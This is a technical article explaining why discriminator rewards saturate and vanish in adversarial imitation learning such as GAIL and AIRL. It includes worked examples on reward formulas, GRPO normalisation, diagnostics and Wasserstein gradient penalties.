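# Discriminator saturation and vanishing rewards in adversarial imitation learning

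## How imitation learning uses a discriminator as a reward

Adversarial imitation learning trains a model, called the policy, to behave like an expert, using recorded examples of the expert's behaviour. It alternates between training the policy and training a discriminator, a classifier that learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's. The higher the probability the discriminator assigns to the policy's behaviour being the expert's, the more reward the policy earns. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known version, GAIL, and tested it on simulated robots. A survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), traces the whole adversarial branch of the field back to GAIL.

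A characteristic failure of the method occurs when the discriminator can too easily tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. It then gives all of the learner's samples nearly the same low score. The discriminator has saturated, and the reward has vanished in the sense that it no longer distinguishes the learner's better attempts from its worse ones.

### Why copying actions drifts

Imitation learning uses terms from reinforcement learning. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the joint angles and speeds of a robot, and an action is what the robot does next. A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Running a policy produces a trajectory, an alternating sequence of states and actions, and the expert's trajectories are the demonstrations. In Ho and Ermon's setting, the learner has only these demonstrations. It cannot ask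 the expert for more, and it receives no reward.

Behavioural cloning, the simplest approach, fits the policy by ordinary supervised learning, with each state in the demonstrations as an input and the expert's action as the correct label. Every training state therefore comes from a trajectory the expert produced. If a cloned walking robot leans slightly too far, it enters a state that a competent walker rarely enters, so it has few or no examples of how to recover, and its next error is likely to be larger. This problem is usually called compounding error. Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016) point out in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* that behavioural cloning breaks a basic assumption of supervised learning, because the policy's predictions change the distribution of inputs it will face.

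GAIL can outperform cloning by a wide margin. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Ho and Ermon reported scores of about 51 for cloning and 3,614 for GAIL with four demonstration trajectories. With 18 trajectories, cloning still scored only 1,949. But they kept only a subsample of each trajectory's steps. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) remark in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this is done to make the task harder, and that cloning is competitive on full trajectories. Cloning also needed less data than GAIL on one of Ho and Ermon's tasks, a reaching arm. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) later gave several methods an equal tuning budget in a different simulator. On Hopper, their cloned policy scored about 1,006 and their version of GAIL about 13. So although cloning does suffer from drift, adversarial training does not reliably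 fix it.

### Matching where the expert goes

What cloning leaves out is the distribution of states. Ho and Ermon work with a quantity that includes it, the occupancy measure:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a|s)\,\big[P_0(s) + \gamma P_1(s) + \gamma^2 P_2(s) + \dots\big]$$

Here $P_t(s)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ at time step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, discounts later steps. Up to a constant factor, $\rho_\pi$ is the distribution of state-action pairs that the policy visits. Each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure also matches the expert's policy.

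An older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, reaches this match indirectly, by searching for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is the best possible. Many of its algorithms must solve a complete reinforcement-learning problem each time they adjust that function. Ho and Ermon avoided this step by borrowing from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced for generating data such as images. A GAN measures the mismatch between two distributions by training a classifier to tell their samples apart.

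### The GAIL loop

Let $D(s,a)$ be the discriminator's probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, so that $D$ near 1 means "expert" and $D$ near 0 means "learner". The two models play a game over one expression:

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

Maximising over $D$ amounts to minimising the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a two-class classifier. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, rewards the policy for keeping its choices random (its entropy $H$); Ho and Ermon set it to zero on all their tasks but one. Training repeats four steps:

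1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, with expert pairs labelled 1 and the fresh learner pairs labelled 0.
3. Score each learner pair with the updated discriminator and convert the score into a reward.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on those rewards. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update.

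*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) explains that the reward depends on a comparison between the demonstrations and the current policy, so it changes whenever the policy does. The discriminator may also see far less expert data than learner data. Kostrikov and colleagues report that GAIL can learn from as few as 200 expert transitions but may need up to 25 million steps of the learner's own experience, a number they reduced by reusing old samples. A discriminator that sees the same 200 positive examples throughout training could easily memorise them.

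The original papers differ in how they label the discriminator's classes. Ho and Ermon's $D$ is high for the learner, and they train the policy to minimise a cost of $\log D$. In the convention used here, where $D$ is high for the expert, that cost becomes the reward $-\log(1-D)$. Kostrikov and colleagues use Ho and Ermon's labels in their loss but the opposite labels in their rewards. Arulkumaran and Lillrank label the expert as 1 but list GAIL's reward as $\log D$, which is not the original function.

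### What an ideal discriminator computes

Write $p$ for the expert's density at some state-action pair and $q$ for the learner's. At that pair the discriminator's objective is $p\log D + q\log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative $p/D - q/(1-D)$ to zero gives the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues proved for GANs:

$$D = \frac{p}{p+q}, \qquad f = \log\frac{D}{1-D} = \log\frac{p}{q}$$

The logit $f$ is the classifier's raw output, which a sigmoid function converts into the probability $D$. With a perfect classifier, $f$ is the log of the ratio between the expert's density and the learner's. If the expert produces a pair three times as often as the learner, then $D = 0.75$ and $f \approx 1.1$. If both produce it equally often, then $D = 0.5$ and $f = 0$. A positive $f$ means the learner should produce the pair more often, and a negative $f$ means it should do so less often.

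Baram and colleagues split the ratio into two factors. In the present notation their result is

$$f(s,a) = \log\frac{\pi_E(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)} + \log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the densities of the state alone. The first term compares the choice of action in a given state, which is all that cloning looks at. The second compares how often expert and learner reach that state in the first place, and it is this term that penalises drift.

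All of this assumes that the discriminator has unlimited capacity and data, and that the expert and policy densities are both above zero. A real network trained on a few hundred demonstrations only estimates the density ratio, and the estimate can be badly wrong where the expert or the policy has no samples.

### Three ways to turn the score into a reward

The three common reward formulas all increase with $D$, so they rank any set of samples identically. They differ in sign and in how far apart they place the samples' rewards.

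| Reward | For an ideal discriminator | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log(1+p/q)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| $\log D$ | $-\log(1+q/p)$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| $f = \log D - \log(1-D)$ | $\log(p/q)$ | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

The sign of the reward matters when the learner can influence how long an episode lasts. Because $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, a policy can increase its return by taking extra steps, as Kostrikov and colleagues show with a three-state example. Their expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The backward step never occurs in the demonstrations, so it receives zero reward but no penalty, and it lets the policy collect the reward for the first step twice. With their discriminator values (0.5 for the first step, 2/3 for the last) and $\gamma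 = 0.99$, the loop returns about 2.44 and the expert's direct route about 1.78. The reward $\log D$ has the opposite bias. It penalizes every step, so ending the episode early can yield a higher return than imitating the expert.

The logit $f$ takes both signs. It is the reward in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed to recover a reward function that stays useful after training. GAIL's discriminator cannot provide one, since at the ideal end point it outputs 0.5 everywhere. AIRL builds the policy's own action probability into the classifier:

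$$D = \frac{e^{f_\theta}}{e^{f_\theta} + \pi(a|s)}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad f = f_\theta - \log\pi(a|s)$$

The network learns only $f_\theta$, which is not the logit $f$. At the end point, $f$ is zero everywhere, but $f_\theta$ equals $\log\pi_E(a|s)$ and still carries information about the expert. Fu and colleagues also split $f_\theta$ into a reward term, which can depend on the state alone, and a correction for how promising the next state is. They then disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". In the new body, a policy retrained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130, GAIL's policy from the original body scored −59, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 316. Without such a change, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well.

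Kostrikov and colleagues also found a bias in $f$. Early in training, the discriminator easily identifies an untrained policy's samples, so most rewards are negative, and the learner often ends its episodes early to avoid more negative rewards.

### The difference from an image GAN

In an image GAN, the generator turns random noise $z$ into an image $x = G(z)$. Every operation from the generator's weights to the discriminator's score is differentiable, so the training signal can pass backwards through the discriminator and the image to the generator. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, one backward pass gives 12,288 numbers, one for each colour value, each showing which way to change that value to raise the score.

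A GAIL policy gets a single number per action. Baram and colleagues traced where the rest is lost. The derivative of $D$ with respect to the action stops at the point where the policy draws a random action, and the derivative with respect to the state goes unused, because the state came out of an environment that the algorithm cannot differentiate. In place of these derivatives the policy uses an estimate from reinforcement learning:

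$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a|s)\; Q(s,a)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $\theta$ now stands for the policy's weights and $Q(s,a)$ is the sum of discounted rewards that followed the action. The update makes well-rewarded actions more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. This estimate is right on average but noisy. Baram and colleagues restored the missing derivatives by training a second network to predict the environment's next state, though with four Hopper demonstrations their score of 3,670 was hardly above GAIL's.

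The policy can learn only from differences in reward between actions it tried. If every action in a single decision earns the same reward $c$, the expected update is $c\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)]$, which is zero because the action probabilities always sum to one. A finite sample still produces an update, but that update is only noise. A discriminator gives a nearly constant reward once expert and learner samples stop overlapping.

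### Language models as policies

A language model fits this scheme in two ways. The complete response can be a single action, with the prompt as the state, or each token (a word or piece of a word) can be an action, with the prompt and the tokens written so far as the state. The expert may be a person or a stronger model. When whole responses are the actions, expert and learner receive the same prompts, so the state term in Baram and colleagues' formula drops out and the ideal logit is the log-ratio of their probabilities of producing that response.

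In text generation, the discriminator's gradient can't reach the generator even when there is no environment between them, because tokens are discrete and no infinitesimal change turns one word into another. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs lists this as an open limitation and suggests reinforcement learning as one way around it. *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016) tried another, replacing the discrete choice with a smooth approximation. Most text GANs used reinforcement learning, according to *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018). In the simplest design, the discriminator reads the finished text, and its single score multiplies the log-probability of every token. Other designs score each step, so that good and bad parts of a text can get different rewards. In Fu and colleagues' related work with simulated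 robots, a discriminator that judged whole trajectories overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor signal. Whether the same holds for whole responses from a language model would need to be tested separately.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common way to make the policy update for language models. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, which receive rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The advantage of response $i$, the number that takes the place of $Q$ in the update, is

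$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token of response $i$ shares it. Subtracting the mean cancels any constant in the reward, so a reward that is always positive no longer favours anything by its sign alone. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. Suppose a confident discriminator gives three responses $D$ values of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. Under $-\log(1-D)$ the rewards all lie within about 0.01 of one another, yet GRPO stretches them to advantages of roughly −0.8, −0.6 and 1.4. Under the logit $f$ they come out near −1.2, 0 and 1.2.

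Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, small reward differences do not by themselves stop learning. But the division magnifies accidental differences as much as meaningful ones, so a nearly flat reward can produce full-sized updates in arbitrary directions. The signal disappears only when all the rewards in a group are exactly equal. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, so implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero.

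## Why the reward goes flat: two separated distributions

The theory of saturation comes from research on image GANs. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that early in training, the generator's images differ so clearly from real ones that the discriminator rejects them with high confidence. They proposed a different generator loss for this reason. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) later showed in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that the problem can persist even when the images look good.

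### When a perfect discriminator exists

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of places where its samples can fall. Arjovsky and Bottou's first theorem covers two distributions whose supports lie in compact (closed and bounded) regions that do not touch, so a positive minimum distance $\delta$ separates the regions. A discriminator $D$ can then equal 1 within $\delta/3$ of the expert's region, equal 0 within $\delta/3$ of the learner's, and change smoothly in between. This $D$ makes no errors, and because it is constant around every sample, its gradient with respect to the input is zero wherever a sample can occur.

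A second theorem lets the supports cross, under three conditions:

- Each support lies in a closed manifold (a smooth curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent) with fewer dimensions than the space around it.
- The two manifolds do not "perfectly align", which they would if they ran along each other or touched without properly crossing.
- Each distribution spreads its probability continuously over its manifold, with no lump of probability on a lower-dimensional piece.

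Two curves that cross in a plane show why this is enough. They meet only at isolated points, and a sample lands on one of those points with probability zero, so a perfect discriminator again exists, with zero gradient at almost every sample. Image generators plausibly meet the first condition. A network that turns 100 random numbers into an image of 12,288 colour values can produce only a thin slice of all possible images, and Arjovsky and Bottou cite evidence that real images also occupy a thin slice.

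A flat $D$ stops an image generator from learning, because the generator's training signal is the gradient of $D$. Suppose a trained discriminator differs from the perfect one by less than $\epsilon$, counting the error in its value and the error in its gradient together, and let $M$ bound how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. Then

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]\big\| < M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

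With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the gradient is smaller than about $0.0101M$, and it approaches zero as the discriminator improves. The loss in this formula is the negative of GAIL's reward $-\log(1-D)$.

The theorems prove only that such a discriminator exists. To test whether training produces one, Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy sometimes reached 1 in fewer than 50 steps, even against the 25-epoch generator, whose images were already very good. In what they call the best case, the gradient that the generator would have received fell by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps.

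They also examined the replacement loss, $-\log D$, and found that it exchanges one problem for another. When both distributions have densities and the discriminator is ideal, a step on this loss follows the gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $p$ is the real distribution and $q$ the generator's. The first term, the average of $\log(q/p)$ over generated samples, heavily penalises samples that the real distribution would almost never produce, and hardly penalises leaving out whole kinds of real sample. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of mismatch that reaches its maximum of $\log 2$ when the distributions do not overlap. Its minus sign means that part of the step pushes the two distributions apart.

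The gradient of $-\log D$ behaves worse when the supports are separated. It equals $-\nabla D/D$, and near a perfect discriminator both the numerator and denominator are close to zero. If their errors behave like independent noise, every component of the update follows a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, which has infinite variance. Arjovsky and Bottou concede that independence is too strong an assumption, but in their experiments the gradients grew much larger and noisier as the discriminator trained, except when the GAN had already converged. Updates with these gradients lowered image quality in every case.

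A perfect discriminator gives every learner sample the same score, and a constant reward produces an expected policy update of zero. The bound on the generator's gradient does not apply directly here, because a reinforcement-learning policy never uses $\nabla_x D$. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, repeated the frozen-generator test on a simulated humanoid learning to walk from 74 motion clips. They tested adversarial motion priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL that compares state transitions and ignores actions. They stopped training the policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples and retrained the discriminator. It reached an accuracy of 1.0 within 75 iterations, and its scores for the policy's motions fell to zero.

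Yet a policy trained with AMP did learn to walk in the same paper. Its average pose error was 0.51 metres, equal to that of the non-adversarial method Diwan and colleagues proposed. They call it an open question why adversarial imitation works as well as it does, and suggest that the discriminator's constantly changing inputs may protect it. This seems plausible because in ordinary training the discriminator is updated for a few steps before the policy changes, whereas the test held the policy fixed until the discriminator had finished training.

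### Two bell curves

A one-dimensional example shows what happens to each reward formula when the overlap is small but not zero. Let the expert's samples follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance 1, and the learner's a normal distribution with mean $-m$ and variance 1. A bell curve never quite reaches zero, so each distribution has the whole line as its support and Arjovsky and Bottou's conditions do not hold. The ideal logit is the difference of the two log-densities:

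$$f(x) = -\frac{(x-m)^2}{2} + \frac{(x+m)^2}{2} = 2mx$$

For $m=2$, this is $f = 4x$. A typical learner sample, at $x=-2$, has $f=-8$ and $D \approx 0.0003$. The best possible classifier splits the line at zero and labels 97.7% of samples correctly, so the discriminator is nearly perfect by the usual measure.

The slope of the reward gives the increase a learner earns by moving its sample slightly towards the expert. Differentiating the three formulas gives

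$$\frac{d}{dx}\big[-\log(1-D)\big] = 2mD, \qquad \frac{d}{dx}\log D = 2m(1-D), \qquad \frac{df}{dx} = 2m$$

| $x$ | $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | Slope | $\log D$ | Slope | $f$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.000006 | 0.000006 | 0.00002 | −12.00 | 4.00 | −12 | 4 |
| −2 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 | −8.00 | 4.00 | −8 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.072 | −4.02 | 3.93 | −4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 | −0.69 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
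| 2 | 0.9997 | 8.00 | 4.00 | −0.0003 | 0.0013 | 8 | 4 |

At the learner's mean, the slope of GAIL's reward is about 0.0013. The logit's slope is 4, roughly 3,000 times as large. Moving both means out to $m=3$ cuts the slope of GAIL's reward at the learner's new mean to about 0.00000009 and raises the logit's slope to 6. The reward $\log D$ stays steep on the learner's side and flattens only on the expert's side, where the learner no longer needs much guidance.

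GAIL's reward gives a somewhat stronger gradient than its slope at the learner's mean suggests, because the learner's samples are spread around that mean. If the policy can adjust only its mean, the expected policy gradient equals the reward's slope averaged over the learner's samples. For $m=2$, that average is about 0.14 for GAIL's reward and 3.9 for $\log D$. But about 96% of the 0.14 comes from the 16% of samples to the right of $x=-1$. A small batch may contain few of these, so the gradient estimate is weak and erratic.

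Experiments only partly support changing the reward formula, the fix this example seems to suggest. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk et al., 2021) compared the formulas across ten simulated control tasks and many combinations of other settings. After correction for episode length, the logit did best on demonstrations from trained agents, with $\log D$ only marginally behind. On human demonstrations, $-\log(1-D)$ did best even though it is the formula that flattens, so something other than slope must account for part of the difference.

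### Where the logit fails too

The bell curves are a favorable case because each expert density extends under the learner's samples, and the ratio between the two densities changes steadily toward the expert. Without that overlap, $p$ is zero at every learner sample, so the ideal logit $\log(p/q)$ is minus infinity at all of them and cannot rank them. *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling* (Pinto and Birmpa, 2026) studies a closely related discriminator, which also may not be finite when supports are disjoint. Pinto and Birmpa add that training data are always finite sets of points, and that two such sets generally do not coincide even if the underlying distributions overlap. A language model can give every possible response some probability, but a few thousand long responses from it and a few thousand from an expert will almost never have a response in common.

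*Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes gradients that vanish in size from gradients whose direction is uninformative. With no limit on the discriminator, the ideal score at a point depends only on the expert and learner densities there. For a learner sample with no expert samples nearby, neither the score nor its gradient indicates where the expert samples are. Changing the reward formula rescales the score, so it can help with the gradient's size but not its direction. When a policy is trained by reinforcement learning, the corresponding faults are rewards that barely differ and rewards whose differences are unrelated to quality.

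A real network outputs finite numbers, which depend on how long it has trained and which features it has used. Suppose one trait $h$ is $+1$ on every expert sample and $-1$ on every learner sample, and the discriminator computes $f = wh$ with a single weight $w$. Its average loss is $\log(1+e^{-w})$, which keeps falling as $w$ grows, so training has no natural stopping point. Every learner sample has the logit $-w$. At $w=8$ the reward is $-8$ under $f$, about $-8$ under $\log D$ and about 0.0003 under $-\log(1-D)$. All three rewards are constant across the learner's samples because $f$ is, however steeply they depend on $f$.

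The shortcut also slows the discriminator's learning about the quality of the behaviour. The derivative of its loss on a learner sample with respect to $f$ is $D$ itself, which is about 0.5 at the start of training. Once the trait has driven $D$ down to 0.0003, this derivative is around 1,500 times smaller.

Such traits have caused GAIL to fail in experiments. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. Their GAIL agent could learn to lift a block but failed when they added two irrelevant blocks. In another test, they gave the expert's gripper a different shade from the learner's, and even a strengthened version of GAIL performed worse. They argue that the problem can grow as the policy improves, because the discriminator can at first tell the expert from the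 learner by competence but must rely on irrelevant traits once the learner is competent too. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes a similar mechanism, in which features that predict the label only within the training set lead the policy towards states that may not correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

Żołna and colleagues' remedy used the first frames of each episode, when neither expert nor learner has done much yet. A discriminator that can tell these frames apart must be using features irrelevant to the task, so they penalised it for doing so. Their agents reached expert level on four manipulation tasks where ordinary GAIL failed. Żołna and colleagues doubt that generic regularisation could have done the same, because irrelevant features are often easier to learn and a strongly restricted network may depend on them even more.

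This objection applies to some degree to most remedies. The most common is a Lipschitz bound, which requires $|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\,|x-y|$ for some constant $L$. Pinto and Birmpa explain that it prevents the discriminator from assigning unrelated scores to an expert sample and a learner sample that lie close together. Zhou and colleagues prove that a penalty on the Lipschitz constant generally restores a useful direction, as a Wasserstein critic also does. But both results concern distance in the discriminator's input space, and a gripper of the wrong colour can be far from the right one in pixels even when the arm moves perfectly.

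### What normalising the rewards can recover

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so shrinking all reward differences by the same factor would leave the advantages unchanged. But saturation under $-\log(1-D)$ also changes the spacing of the rewards. When $D$ is tiny, this reward is close to $e^f$, where $f$ is the discriminator's logit, so a response whose logit is 5 higher than another's gets a reward about 150 times as large. If one response in a group of eight is far ahead, its advantage is about 2.65 and the other seven all get about −0.38, even if their logits differ widely. GRPO then treats those seven as equally bad, whereas using $f$ as the reward would preserve their spacing.

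The cancellation is also inexact in practice, because the small constant in the denominator starts to matter when the rewards are very small. With a standard deviation of $10^{-8}$ and a constant of $10^{-6}$, the advantages are about a hundredth of their proper size. Rounding can erase them entirely. In 32-bit arithmetic, $1-D$ rounds to exactly 1 once $D$ is below about $3\times10^{-8}$ (a logit of about −17.3), so a program that computes $D$ first and then $-\log(1-D)$ will return zero for every such sample. In the bell-curve example with $m=3$, this affects more than half of the learner's samples. Computing the reward from the logit, with a routine for $\log(1+e^f)$ that stays accurate at small values, avoids the rounding. Clipping rewards creates similar ties, because all rewards beyond the limit become equal.

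Normalisation cannot restore an ordering that the discriminator has lost. Suppose the part of the reward that reflects quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 within a group, and unrelated variation has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between reward and quality is then about 0.10. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation does not change this correlation, and the policy receives full-sized updates that are almost all noise. In the one-trait example, where all the rewards are equal, the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

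### Why the discriminator gets ahead

The discriminator has an easier learning task than the policy. It learns by supervised learning, with a correct label for every sample and an exact gradient. The policy gets only one number per action or response and must estimate its gradient from noisy comparisons. *Recent Trends in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2023), a review that discusses a GAIL variant designed to counter this imbalance, explains that because the discriminator learns faster, it identifies every pair the policy produces, and the policy gets low rewards with little variation. *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control* (2021) describes the same problem in animation, where the discriminator gives very low rewards whatever progress the character makes, and compares it with the vanishing gradients that over-trained discriminators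 cause in ordinary GANs.

Scarce expert data worsen the problem. *Imitation Learning from Pixel-Level Demonstrations by HashReward* (2019) attributes GAIL's failures on Atari games to discriminators that overfit because there are rarely enough demonstrations to cover the large space of screen images. An overfitted discriminator can reject even behaviour very similar to the expert's.

The obvious response is to train the discriminator more slowly, and Orsini and colleagues found that its best learning rate may be roughly 100 to 300 times smaller than the policy's. However, a slower discriminator's score lags behind the current policy. They also tried starting from a behaviourally cloned policy, but this helped less than one might expect. The policy's quality usually fell quickly at first because the untrained discriminator and value network gave it arbitrary feedback.

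### What to log

Training accuracy alone can't distinguish a memorised training set from a real difference between expert and learner. The first measurement to add is accuracy on held-out expert demonstrations, split by whole trajectory because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. If the discriminator gets 99% of its training demonstrations right but only 60% of the held-out ones, it has memorised the training set. If both figures are high, the two sources do differ, though perhaps only in an irrelevant trait. The early frames used by Żołna and colleagues can help check for this, because accuracy should be close to 50% on material that contains no task behaviour.

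The spread of logits among the learner's samples is a more direct measure of whether the reward can train the policy. In the bell-curve example with $m=2$, the average logits of expert and learner are 16 apart, and the learner's logits have a standard deviation of 4. In the one-trait example with $w=8$, the averages are also 16 apart, but the learner's logits have a standard deviation of zero. Accuracy is high in both cases, yet only the first discriminator can train a policy. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so for a language model the spread should be measured among those responses. It's better to log $f$ than $D$, because values of $D$ near zero look alike on a plot.

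A wide spread in the discriminator's output may still be noise. Diwan and colleagues added increasing amounts of disturbance to expert motions and recorded the AMP discriminator's output. The output fell on average as the motions moved further from the originals, but its standard deviation at any given distance was large compared with its mean. Where the true return is available, as in a simulator or on problems with checkable answers, the best test is the rank correlation between the true return and the learned reward, which compares their orderings and ignores scale. For single responses, all three reward formulas must give the same rank correlation because each increases with $D$. For episodes of many steps, the correlations can differ because the sum of the rewards depends on the spacing between reward values and on the number of steps.

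Healthy discriminator statistics do not guarantee a better policy. *TAD* (2026) reports experiments on a robot policy that acts on camera images and written instructions. In one run, a combination of four changes lowered the discriminator's accuracy to about 0.78, well short of saturation, but the robot succeeded in only 26.2% of evaluations, close to its level before adversarial training. Another run replaced the discriminator's score with random noise, and success during training still peaked at 42%. The two percentages come from different kinds of test and are not directly comparable. But the noise run shows how high success during training can rise by chance, and it is a simple control to run before crediting an increase to the discriminator.

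## Gradient penalties in off-policy imitation

A gradient penalty is a term in the discriminator's loss that discourages its output from changing too quickly with its input. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed et al., 2017) introduced the standard version for image generation. Off-policy imitation methods, which train on stored samples from earlier versions of the policy as well as new ones, soon adopted it.

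### The Wasserstein critic

A Wasserstein GAN replaces the classifier with a critic, a network whose output $f(x)$ is an unrestricted score instead of a probability. The critic maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[f(x)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad |f(x)-f(y)| \le |x-y|$$

The largest gap such a function can reach is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If all the expert samples sit at one point and all the learner samples at another four units away, the Wasserstein-1 distance is 4, and it falls to 3 when the learner samples move one unit closer. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ in both cases because the two points don't overlap.

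Without the Lipschitz bound, no critic would be best, because doubling $f$ doubles the gap. The first Wasserstein GAN imposed the bound by clipping every weight to a small range. Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipping pushed weights to the two ends of the range and produced very simple critics. In a 12-layer critic, gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at all three clipping limits they tried.

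### How the penalty works

Gulrajani and colleagues limited the critic's slope directly. For each training pair, their algorithm does the following:

1. Draw an expert sample $x$, a learner sample $\tilde{x}$ and a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1.
2. Mix the samples to get a point on the straight line between them, $\hat{x} = \epsilon x + (1-\epsilon)\tilde{x}$.
3. Compute the gradient of the critic's output with respect to $\hat{x}$, and take its length (its norm).
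4. Add the squared difference between that length and 1, times a weight $\lambda$, to the loss.

The critic then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[f(\tilde{x})] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[f(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} f(\hat{x})\|_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

with $\lambda = 10$ in all their experiments. Suppose the expert sample is 2, the learner sample is −2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.25, so that $\hat{x} = -1$. If the critic's slope there is 4, the penalty is $10 \times (4-1)^2 = 90$. The mixing step assumes that the average of two inputs makes sense, as it does for joint angles but not for words.

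The target of 1 comes from a property of the best possible critic. Gulrajani and colleagues prove that when learner samples are paired with expert samples to minimise the total distance between them, the best critic has a gradient of norm 1 along the line joining each pair. Their algorithm pairs samples at random, so the proof motivates the method but does not guarantee that it enforces the bound. They also removed batch normalisation from the critic, because it makes each sample's score depend on the rest of the batch.

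The penalty made training much more reliable. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small images and counted a run as a success if its Inception score, a measure of image quality, exceeded 5. The standard GAN and the penalised critic both succeeded on 42 architectures, and only the penalised critic succeeded on another 147. The standard GAN never succeeded where the penalised critic failed. On equivalent architectures, though, image quality was comparable.

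A one-sided version penalises only gradients with norm above 1, which is closer to what the Lipschitz bound requires. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) recommends it, reporting more stable training and less sensitivity to $\lambda$. Gulrajani and colleagues had found the two-sided version slightly better in early tests but did not investigate the difference fully.

### Adding the penalty to a classifier

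A cross-entropy discriminator already has an ideal logit, $\log(p/q)$, wherever the expert's and learner's densities overlap. The penalty therefore acts as a regulariser there, making the trained logit a compromise between the log-ratio and a function that changes slowly. Where the densities do not overlap, the penalty also stops the logit from growing indefinitely. In the earlier one-trait example, where the trait is $+1$ on every expert sample and $-1$ on every learner sample, a slope limit of 1 caps the weight at 1. $D$ then settles at 0.27 on learner samples instead of falling towards zero.

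Adding a constant to a Wasserstein critic's scores leaves its loss unchanged, so the sign of its reward is arbitrary, whereas cross-entropy fixes the constant for a classifier. The two-sided penalty, which pushes the gradient norm toward 1, also suits a classifier poorly late in training. Once the learner matches the expert, the ideal logit is flat, so its gradient is zero and the penalty equals $\lambda$.

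For the two bell curves with $m=2$, the ideal logit is $f(x)=4x$. With an exact slope limit of 1, the cross-entropy loss is lowest at $f(x)=x$.

| $x$ | $D$, no limit | Slope of $-\log(1-D)$, no limit | $D$, limit of 1 | Slope of $-\log(1-D)$, limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.000006 | 0.00002 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| −2 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0.018 | 0.072 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
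| 2 | 0.9997 | 4.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

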